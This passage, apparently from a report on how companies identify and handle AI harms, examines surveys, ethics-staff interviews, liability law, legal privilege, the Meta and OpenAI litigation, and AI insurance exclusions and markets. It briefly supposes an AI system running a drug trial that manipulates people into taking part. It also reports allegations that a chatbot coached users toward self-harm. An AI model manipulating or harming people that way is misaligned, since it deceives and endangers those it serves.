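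Other surveys add little on this point. In a KPMG poll reported by Cybersecurity Dive, three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risk of AI tools. The question combined the two risks, so the poll does not show how many worried about each. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) concluded that organisations acknowledge AI risks but are slow to reduce them. It drew on a McKinsey survey, so it does not independently confirm McKinsey's results.

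All these figures come from people describing their own employers. "Working to mitigate" could mean a tested control or a sentence in a policy, and ASIC's review suggests that the difference is large, since some firms with fairness policies could not show how they applied them. Respondents choose from a list of risks, which may prompt them to tick one that their company has never discussed. A survey also cannot reveal a harm that nobody in the company has noticed. McKinsey sells advice on managing AI, which gives it an interest in finding unsolved problems.

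The surveys support the argument that categories help by giving a danger an owner. McKinsey scored organisations on a four-level scale of maturity in responsible AI. Those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. Companies that already cared about AI risk may have been more likely to appoint an owner, so the gap does not prove that appointing one raised their scores.

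Fairness is also harder to track than security. A security team can count unrepaired weaknesses, but the standardised data needed to measure progress over time on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A manager who wants to reduce bias may therefore struggle to show that last year's spending had any effect.

### How a concern gets a hearing

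Interviews can show what happens after staff notice a harm but before they get money to deal with it. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Companies most often acted only under outside pressure, such as press coverage or regulation. Fairness work could go undone because nobody was sure whose job it was. In those companies someone had seen the problem, but there was no role or reporting line for raising it with senior staff.

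Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied the staff in charge of ethics at technology companies. They argue that these staff work within a market logic, in which ethical commitments must be compatible with commercial success. This gives staff a reason to present a concern about unequal treatment as a threat to the company's sales, reputation or legal position. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that ethics staff struggled to get their work prioritised over product launches, and that their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. People who raised these concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

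Rewording a concern can get it funded, but it can also end the discussion early. One firm in ASIC's review used another company's AI to index the documents that people submit with insurance claims, which can contain sensitive personal information. Staff recognised that claimants might object. The firm decided not to tell them specifically, explaining in its documents that its privacy policy already mentioned sharing data with third parties and that the data stayed in Australia. Staff treated the possible objection as a question about privacy rules and settled it without asking the claimants.

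The people who check such decisions may be unable to challenge them. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where systems made automated decisions or acted on their own. AI risks also span security, privacy, legal compliance, conduct and purchasing, which firms often reviewed separately. An auditor may therefore confirm that the privacy and security checks are complete while nobody examines how the system affects people. The bank risk officers whom Mikes interviewed had similarly limited their work, leaving systemic problems to their directors.

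Interview studies have their own bias. People who work on AI ethics have a professional interest in the subject and personal experience of the refusals, while the managers who refused them might describe the same decisions as sensible priorities. The three studies also concentrate on technology companies and predate the spread of generative AI. The studies are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are.

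Some evidence suggests that new categories and procedures help. Rakova and colleagues found companies that had begun to build fairness work into their existing structures. Another firm in ASIC's review had introduced a rule that staff must consider whether to tell customers about AI, which made the question routine for new systems. The firm had not applied the rule to an older model that directly affected people making insurance claims. Staff told ASIC that they had weighed the costs and benefits of disclosure when they introduced that model years earlier, but without any formal process ("It wasn't in our process then; it is now").

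## How legal liability affects what firms write down

People who sue a company can demand its internal documents, much as a regulator can. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has reason to find harm before it leads to a claim, but also to be careful about what its staff write down.

### Why a company that pays should look for harm

Liability deters harm by moving its cost from the victim to the company that could have prevented it. Suppose a lender expects £2 million in claims from applicants its model wrongly rejects, and a £100,000 test would halve that amount. Testing would save the lender £900,000.

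Liability rules also affect how hard a company looks for harms. Under negligence law, an injured person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts interpret this narrowly. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks an AI developer that had run all the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Negligence law therefore encourages a company to run the tests its competitors run, but gives it less reason to look for harms that no standard test covers.

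### Harms that never become claims

Many victims cannot trace a harm to its source. A rejected borrower may not know that a model made the decision, and the lender may have bought the model from another company. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI makes tracing harder because its workings are opaque, its behaviour changes and several companies in different countries may have built it. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives a patient false advice, the patient may have a claim against the local firm, but the law on the American company's responsibility is unsettled.

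Even a victim who can identify the chatbot responsible may not obtain redress. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran's paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often victims give up, but its argument is consistent with company filings, in which firms warned about harm to society much less often than about system failures.

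### Damages larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. Suppose a company has £2 billion in assets and its AI system has a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of damage. A safeguard that halved this chance would reduce the expected harm to the public by £500 million. It would reduce the company's expected loss by only £10 million, because the company cannot lose more than its assets. The company would therefore lose money by spending £30 million on the safeguard.

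Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. Any realistic damages award would bankrupt the company and exceed its insurance, so further harm would make no difference to its finances. The same problem can arise with much smaller harms if the company is a start-up with little money.

### When a written finding becomes evidence

A company may also find harm and avoid writing it down, because in American lawsuits each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers for legal advice, and a related rule protects documents it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Both can cover the work of consultants whom a lawyer hires to help with a case, but they usually do not cover a report that an engineer writes to improve a product.

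Suppose a breach leads to a £10 million claim, and a court would have a 20% chance of finding the company negligent. If the claimants obtain a report recommending a repair that the company never made, the chance might rise to 60%, and the expected cost from £2 million to £6 million. The report would not have weakened the company's defence in this way if the company had made the repair. A lawyer who doubts that the client will follow every recommendation therefore has a reason to avoid putting recommendations in writing.

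*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence that lawyers act on this reasoning. It draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how a cyberattack happened. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

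Several lawyers also wanted no written recommendations. One described the fear that investigators would propose nine improvements, the client would make three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack.

Lawyers became more cautious after court rulings in 2020, including one against the bank Capital One, made them doubt that they could keep written reports confidential. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three-quarters now produced none.

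Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to request a report when the investigation had found extremely poor security or a lawsuit was likely. A company could therefore have the worst records of the attacks it had most to learn from.

Many lawyers thought explaining the recommendations aloud was enough. Investigators disagreed, and some compared this to the game of telephone. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block. Investigators also said IT staff struggle to get money for repairs without a document showing that outside experts recommended them.

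### Risk assessments before anything goes wrong

Assessments made before an attack are closer to a risk register. Companies commission them for ordinary business reasons, so most lawyers doubted that privilege would protect the assessments. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that part of their job was to prevent assessments that made the client's security look bad. They particularly objected to red labels and dramatic "high-risk" warnings.

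After one terrible result, a lawyer told the assessors not to write a final report and to "just keep this in draft form". Another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before the client saw the document, and a third said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. A red label is meant to get managers' attention, so removing it can affect which risks they notice, even if every fact stays in the text.

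The lawyers defended softening reports on the grounds that security firms exaggerate dangers to sell more services. If so, a calmer report might be more accurate. Most interviewees also considered the idea that fear of disclosure stops companies from assessing their security "more theoretical rather than real", because preventing attacks is worth far more than avoiding an awkward document. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022), an early account of the project, had suggested that the rules might discourage security audits, but by 2023 the researchers had found only limited evidence of this. The interviews show that lawyers soften some assessments, but give little reason to think that companies stop making them.

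Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, who would know more about the rest of the risk register. Cyberattacks also differ from many AI harms, because a company usually discovers an attack and soon calls a lawyer. Slower harms may have no clear moment of discovery, so lawyers might never see them.

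The researchers proposed a new privilege for investigations after an attack, whether or not a lawyer takes part, and a duty to disclose specific forensic evidence. The privilege alone would let companies investigate freely but make it harder to hold them responsible.

### Lawyers and research on users at Meta

The most direct evidence about algorithmic products comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described four internal Meta documents in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The documents record researchers discussing advice from Meta's lawyers. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

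Two of the documents contained advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages.

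Judge Williams ruled that privilege did not protect the communications because of an exception for those that further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to apply the exception but did not decide whether Meta had followed the advice. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

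A federal court in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. The lawyer Michael Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that the court found no destruction of evidence. Staff had discussed rewording a study proposal but left it unchanged. They did change the slides, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, and the court ordered the company to hand them over.

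A state court in Los Angeles also rejected the exception. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the court held that lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026 the District's appeals court let Williams's ruling stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error", in the words of the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

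The courts disagreed about whether the advice was misconduct, but the record shows that lawyers proposed changes to internal material on harm to teenagers. Keeping the old slides helps the people suing Meta, who can compare the versions, more than it helps an executive who sees only the final one.

The former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn alleged to a US Senate subcommittee that researchers on sensitive subjects had to send plans, data and reports to an assigned legal partner for approval at every stage (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). In one of his studies, 44% of users of Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks. Afterwards, he said, Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

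If this account is accurate, it is close to clear evidence of deliberate ignorance, since leaving questions in a survey takes very little effort. Sattizahn also alleged that Meta made him erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands in virtual reality. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

Meta called the claims at the Senate hearing "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to Fox News. It said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety. Those approvals are evidence against a claim that Meta did no such research, but not against the allegation that lawyers removed particular questions.

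*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, uses documents supplied by whistleblowers to describe a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. If the description is right, Meta had a category for these harms that made them harder to study.

Businesses defend lawyers' involvement as ordinary and useful. The Chamber of Commerce argues that lawyers should correct drafts in which one employee's speculation is presented as the company's conclusion, or someone without legal training calls a mistake "negligence". It also fears that companies will stop asking lawyers how to obey the law if they cannot rely on confidentiality.

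In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the California litigation, said that lawyers' comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she refused to bar Sattizahn's testimony entirely but doubted that it was relevant to a case about social media. Her view would make more of these conversations public. It could also lead companies to put fewer of them in writing, if they respond as they did to the Capital One ruling.

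### What lawsuits bring into the open

Much of the evidence about Meta is public only because somebody sued or spoke out. A New Mexico jury examined many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety, according to Newsday. Lawsuits can also change how a company studies harm. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled the claims of 47 states in August 2026. The terms include an independent auditor and a research foundation that will receive data from users who consent, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. If the foundation is independent, it can study teenagers' wellbeing without asking Meta's lawyers to approve its questions.

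Chatbot makers now face similar suits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system can be perfect. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

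Attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, so a case can go ahead even if many of the people affected never complain. After such a case, a chatbot company whose risk register had no heading for worsening delusions can list them as a legal risk, with an owner and an estimated cost. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards and more rigorous testing from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One lawsuit or official letter can therefore prompt a whole industry to look for the same harm.

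A lawsuit may only publicise a harm that staff had already noticed. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to PBS News' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). If so, the problem was not a missing risk category. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after Florida and many private claimants had sued. The lawsuits may have prompted the release, or the company may have planned it before they were filed.

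The new category may also leave out some of the harm. Staff who take their risk categories from these complaints will look for suicide, violence and delusions, especially among teenagers, but may not look for adults who slowly come to depend on a chatbot for every decision.

The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, partly by deceiving adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). In a deception case, a document showing what the company knew when it called its product safe can be powerful evidence. This gives companies a reason to fix the harm, but also to record less about it. Sattizahn says Meta tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, told Congress in 2021 about its products' effects on teenagers.

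### Weil's case for stricter liability

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite. Even a developer that had taken reasonable care would pay for harm caused by the technology's dangerous nature. The developer could not rely on having completed the standard tests, and would have to consider whether to release the system at all. Weil thinks developers can judge this better than regulators because they know more about their systems.

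Strict liability would also make some internal documents less dangerous to the company, because a claimant who does not have to prove carelessness has less use for a report showing that the company ignored a recommendation. Weil does not make this argument, but it suggests that the choice of legal rule affects how much staff can safely write down.

Some disasters would be too large for a company to pay for, so Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The court would make the company pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system could cause a catastrophe.

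The method works only if near misses are common. The company with £2 billion in assets could cause a £100 billion disaster. If there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, a court could add £100 million to the damages for each near miss, which the company could pay. If there were only ten, the court would have to add £10 billion to each, five times what the company owns. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do medicines.

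Weil argues that strict liability would slow innovation only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that developers should slow down in that case. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists several problems that strict liability would not solve. Companies would still spend too little on safety research that competitors can copy. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and governments can often avoid being sued. Nobody could claim damages for diffuse harms such as election interference or misinformation, so even a strict rule would give a company little reason to look for them.

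Punitive damages could also make companies reluctant again to put findings in writing. To decide how much worse a near miss could have been, a court would want the company's own analysis of what went wrong, so the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to ask investigators not to write one.

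## How insurance sorts AI losses

A company can buy insurance against large damages awards. But insurers cover some losses and exclude others, so a risk manager who renews a policy learns which AI failures the company would have to pay for itself. Insurers' categories may therefore affect which harms the company looks for.

### What makes a loss insurable

Insurers collect premiums from many policyholders and pay the few who suffer a loss. Berliner set out the conditions under which this works in 1982, and Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them into six:

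- Chance: nobody can predict whether or when a particular policyholder will suffer the loss.
- Measurable odds: the insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how large.
- Independence: one policyholder's loss does not make the others' more likely.
- A bounded maximum: the insurer knows the most it could have to pay.
- An affordable premium: the insurer can charge enough to cover its costs, and customers will still buy.
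- No intent: the policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose or stop taking care because it has insurance.

Independence is the hardest condition for some AI losses to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs £1 million. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed £20 million less than once in 500 years, so £10 million in premiums and £10 million in reserves would nearly always cover the claims. If investors want 5% a year on the reserves, each company's premium rises from £10,000 to £10,500.

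Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and the failure is in the model itself. The insurer still pays £10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. It needs £990 million in reserves, and the investors' return raises each premium to £59,500. Few companies would pay that to insure against an expected loss of £10,000.

The table applies the six conditions to the defamatory answer and the billing error from the earlier model. It also applies them to a shared model's failure, following Leung and colleagues' judgment.

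| Condition | Chatbot libels a businessman | Billing tool overcharges 400,000 customers by £2 | A model that many companies share fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | No, the error is certain | Yes |
| Measurable odds | Mostly | Poorly, because few customers complain | Partly |
| Independence | Mostly | Only if other companies use different tools | No |
| Bounded maximum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes, if the libel is unlikely | Hardly worth buying | No |
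| No intent | Yes | Only until staff know of the error | Yes |

The libel claim is close to an ordinary insurable loss. At the 50% chance used earlier, the premium would have to exceed £100,000, but a company that reduced the chance to 1% might pay a little over £2,000. Its managers could see from the difference in premiums what a safer chatbot was worth.

The billing error gives an insurer almost nothing to cover. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes, so it does not cover the £784,000 that customers never recover. The remaining £16,000 is a small, predictable expense. Insurance therefore leaves out diffuse harm for the same reason the risk register does.

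### Policies that never mention AI

Most companies bought their liability insurance before anyone considered AI. An AI-related loss that such a policy may cover is called a silent AI exposure. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to "silent cyber", the hacking losses that insurers found their ordinary policies might cover even though they had never priced them. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required insurers to state in certain property contracts whether they covered cyber losses.

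Libel shows how silent cover works. American companies usually have commercial general liability insurance, in which Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury". According to *The AI Coverage Gap*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, Coverage B traditionally applies to defamation and invasion of privacy. If a policy doesn't mention AI, a company can argue that a libel by its chatbot is covered like any other.

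Coverage is less clear in other cases. A cyber policy may pay for unauthorised access to a computer system, but an AI agent that deletes a company's orders may have used permissions that staff gave it. Leung and colleagues note that insurers also disagree about whether a fake video of an executive counts as a "direct" communication under a fraud policy. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer doesn't charge specifically for it, and nothing prompts the company to find out what its AI could do.

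### The new exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. This ISO is unrelated to the standards body whose definition of risk many companies use. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents, describes them in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

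| Form | Part of the insurance | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury, including libel |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

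The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". A chatbot plainly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a credit score counts as a response. Most of the systems in ASIC's review of Australian financial firms were predictive models like those that produce credit scores. Policies with these exclusions may therefore neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from many of the AI systems that affect consumers most.

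An exclusion for claims "arising out of" generative AI could apply broadly. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. He says the exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

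The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, professional errors and similar lines. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", generative or not. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, it also excludes claims about a company's own AI policies and procedures. Directors whose policies contain this exclusion might have to defend themselves without insurance if shareholders sued over how they had managed AI.

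An insurance exclusion for AI can make the risk more visible, because a risk manager can no longer write "insured" beside it. But it also gives staff a reason to keep fewer records. If a builder notes which estimates came from AI, its insurer can use the notes to refuse a claim. Under a policy that specifically covers AI, the builder would instead have a reason to keep those notes, since it would have to show that AI caused the loss. No study has yet tested whether companies respond in either way.

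### How many policies carry an exclusion

Insurers in most American states must file new policy wording with a regulator, and these filings are public. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), a later article by the same journalist, repeats the count of 2,369 filing records under a headline about policies. The number of records doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion, because one approved form can appear in thousands of policies or in none. An insurer that files three forms in 50 places creates 150 records, so fewer than 30 such insurers could account for the whole total.

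Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains why insurers file wording they may not use. It calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter, who decides which risks the insurer accepts and on what terms, can apply to some customers and not others. Some states also let an insurer use a form if the regulator does not object within a set time, so filing early starts that waiting period.

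The same article reports that Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, analysed forms that insurers submitted between January and 21 April 2026. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main policy has reached its limit. A company could therefore keep silent cover for a small AI loss but have no cover for the part of a large loss that exceeds its main policy's limit.

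Regulators have rarely refused AI exclusions. In the Insuraviews data, they had approved over 41% of the exclusions and refused less than 1%, with no decision reported for the rest. The Information found that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. States that refused exclusions objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new AI laws.

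It is much harder to establish how many insurers use the exclusions than whether they are permitted to. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the three forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most insurers were still silent on AI. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but his company sells the cover that customers would then need.

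There is also little experience of how the exclusions work in a dispute. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" on AI (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By late 2026 insurers could lawfully use an exclusion in nearly every state, and several of the largest had filed one, but no public count shows how many companies have one in their policy.

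### Insurance written for AI

Other insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The oldest that Leung and colleagues list is Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018. It insures an AI seller's promise to customers that a system will perform at a certain level, so it can pay out when a model gradually becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training (model drift). Younger firms such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer liability insurance for false outputs and failures by AI agents.

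Testudo's policy shows which AI harms this market covers. As Big “I” describes it, the policy covers other people's financial losses from AI errors, as well as defamation, intellectual property infringement, bodily injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of protected information. The retailer could insure against the libel and the leak of addresses. In principle, it could also insure against the misstated refund rules, but only for customers who made a claim.

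Testudo also monitors AI lawsuits and gives insurance brokers reports on their clients' exposure to AI claims. This could alert a company to harms it had not considered, especially if it buys its chatbot from a supplier and has no AI specialists. But these would be harms that people already sue over. So far, AI lawsuits have mostly concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and misleading statements to investors, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management.

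### A map of 55 threats

Leung and colleagues tried to chart the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 products that specifically cover AI, six traditional kinds of insurance and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, was silent on it or had taken no visible position.

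Only 461 combinations showed any position. Of these, 53% were cover, 28% silence and 20% exclusion. The researchers then sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specific cover exists | False outputs, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, model drift, bias |
| Silent exposure | Staff using AI tools without approval, attackers running up a company's AI bill |
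| Active exclusion | Errors in AI-generated specifications, code or drawings by design professionals |
| Outside conventional private insurance | AI agents whose set-up leaves them open to data theft, false claims to investors about AI, failure of a widely shared model |

The tiers overlap because one insurer may exclude what another sells. Leung and colleagues therefore treat an exclusion as a commercial choice, not proof that the loss is uninsurable. Libel, for example, meets the conditions for insurance, and Testudo offers cover for it separately, although CG 40 48 removes it from a general policy.

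The map shows what insurers claim in public. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and did not examine signed contracts. They accept that examining contracts would yield substantially fewer cases of cover. They may also have undercounted exclusions. They marked Verisk's forms as excluding only three threats because the public wording names those directly, but a court could read "arising out of" to include many more.

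The list of threats has its own gaps. Leung and colleagues took most of it from catalogues that security specialists maintain, chiefly those of OWASP and MITRE. Ten of the 55 threats concern add-on skills for AI agents, while only one concerns a failure across many companies. The list includes bias, but none of its eight groups is devoted to harm to jobs, the environment or public information. The catalogues also split some dangers into narrow types, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in what an AI system reads. The researchers acknowledge that this splitting partly accounts for the total of 55. As in the fault-tree experiments, a reader could easily mistake the number of entries for the size of the danger.

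A companion study compared this map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Breadth of cover had little relation to how often each threat occurred. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Leung and colleagues treat the comparison as a first step towards real claims data. The zero for drift may be misleading, because a model that gradually gets worse rarely produces an event for journalists to report, so Munich Re may be insuring a real harm that incident databases miss.

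### When many companies share a model

Leung and colleagues argue that only one of their hard cases is a new problem for insurance. A company can protect a badly configured agent by changing its set-up, and insurers have always refused to cover deliberate lies to investors. The new problem is that thousands of companies depend on a few AI developers, so a single faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once. None of the 26 items they examined covers losses that accumulate across policyholders.

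Not everyone thinks the risk of many companies claiming at once is new. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers already face it. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit companies in every industry, so insurers limit how much cyber risk they take on and keep deductibles high. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, was likewise "not certain" in October 2026 that any AI risk is entirely unlike those insurers have considered before, Saini reports. The disagreement matters little to a company that needs cover, because insurers' experience with cyber and other earlier risks has not produced an insurer that can pay everyone at once.

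Leung and colleagues compare six ways to fill the gap. AI developers can promise to compensate customers for certain claims, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do to a limited extent. Companies can arrange a second supplier. Firms in the same industry can form a joint insurer, or insurers can share the largest losses in a pool. Investors can buy catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a defined disaster happens. Governments can cover losses above a threshold, as the United States does for terrorism.

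A catastrophe bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe, and AI has none that reliably matches insured losses. An outage might serve as the trigger, but then the bond would not pay out if a model kept running and refused loans to the same creditworthy borrowers at every bank.

Insurers still have a better view of systemic risk than their customers. An insurer that covers many companies and asks which model each one uses can see that their losses would occur together. It also has a strong reason to ask, because it would bear the combined loss. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first by limiting cover for such losses or excluding failures by a named AI supplier. Either would at least bring the shared supplier to a risk manager's attention.

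### Whether insurers make companies look harder

Scholars have long debated "regulation by insurance", the idea that insurers can act like private regulators by demanding safer behaviour in return for cover. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it will work for most AI risks, because of what happened with cyber insurance.

Early cyber insurers lacked data on attacks because companies generally did not have to report them and feared for their reputations if they did. State laws did require companies to report breaches of personal data, so insurers built their first category of cyber risk around those breaches, and most early policies covered little else. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

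Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had actually set up its safeguards, and brokers and customers pressed them to keep checks light. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that paid for better security often got no discount. Insurers found it easier to limit claims, including by bringing in lawyers who kept findings confidential. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar pressures with AI, and Testudo's decision to sell cover without invasive audits is consistent with that.

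Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sets out when insurance should reduce harm. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain if governments accepted the argument, although he discloses that the company did not fund the research. In his model, insurance first makes companies less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Insurers then try to undo this by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions, charging careful customers less or refusing to pay for reckless conduct. Harm falls only if these efforts outweigh the loss of care.

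Insurers are most likely to look for dangers that companies neglect when the companies have little incentive to look themselves, for example because a disaster would bankrupt them or because rivals could copy their safety research for free. Suppose many companies use the same AI model, and a £500,000 test would halve its chance of failing. If each company would save only £5,000 a year in expected losses, none would pay for the test alone. An insurer that covered 200 of them would save £1 million a year, so it would have reason to pay for the test.

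Trout argues that whether insurers make the effort depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. He sees the most potential in catastrophic accidents that injure people other than a company's customers. He sees much less in small risks and in harm from products, because customers who dislike a product can stop buying it. That reasoning does not apply to the billing error, since customers who never notice an overcharge have no reason to leave. But an insurer would not help them either, because it would receive almost no claims. Even on the more hopeful account, then, insurance is unlikely to do much about diffuse harm.

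In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. He argues that AI insurers could start with similar methods, because testing a live AI system for weaknesses is cheap. He adds that premiums based on company size still discourage companies from taking on too much risky activity. That may be true, but a premium based on revenue gives a company no reason to look for a particular fault.

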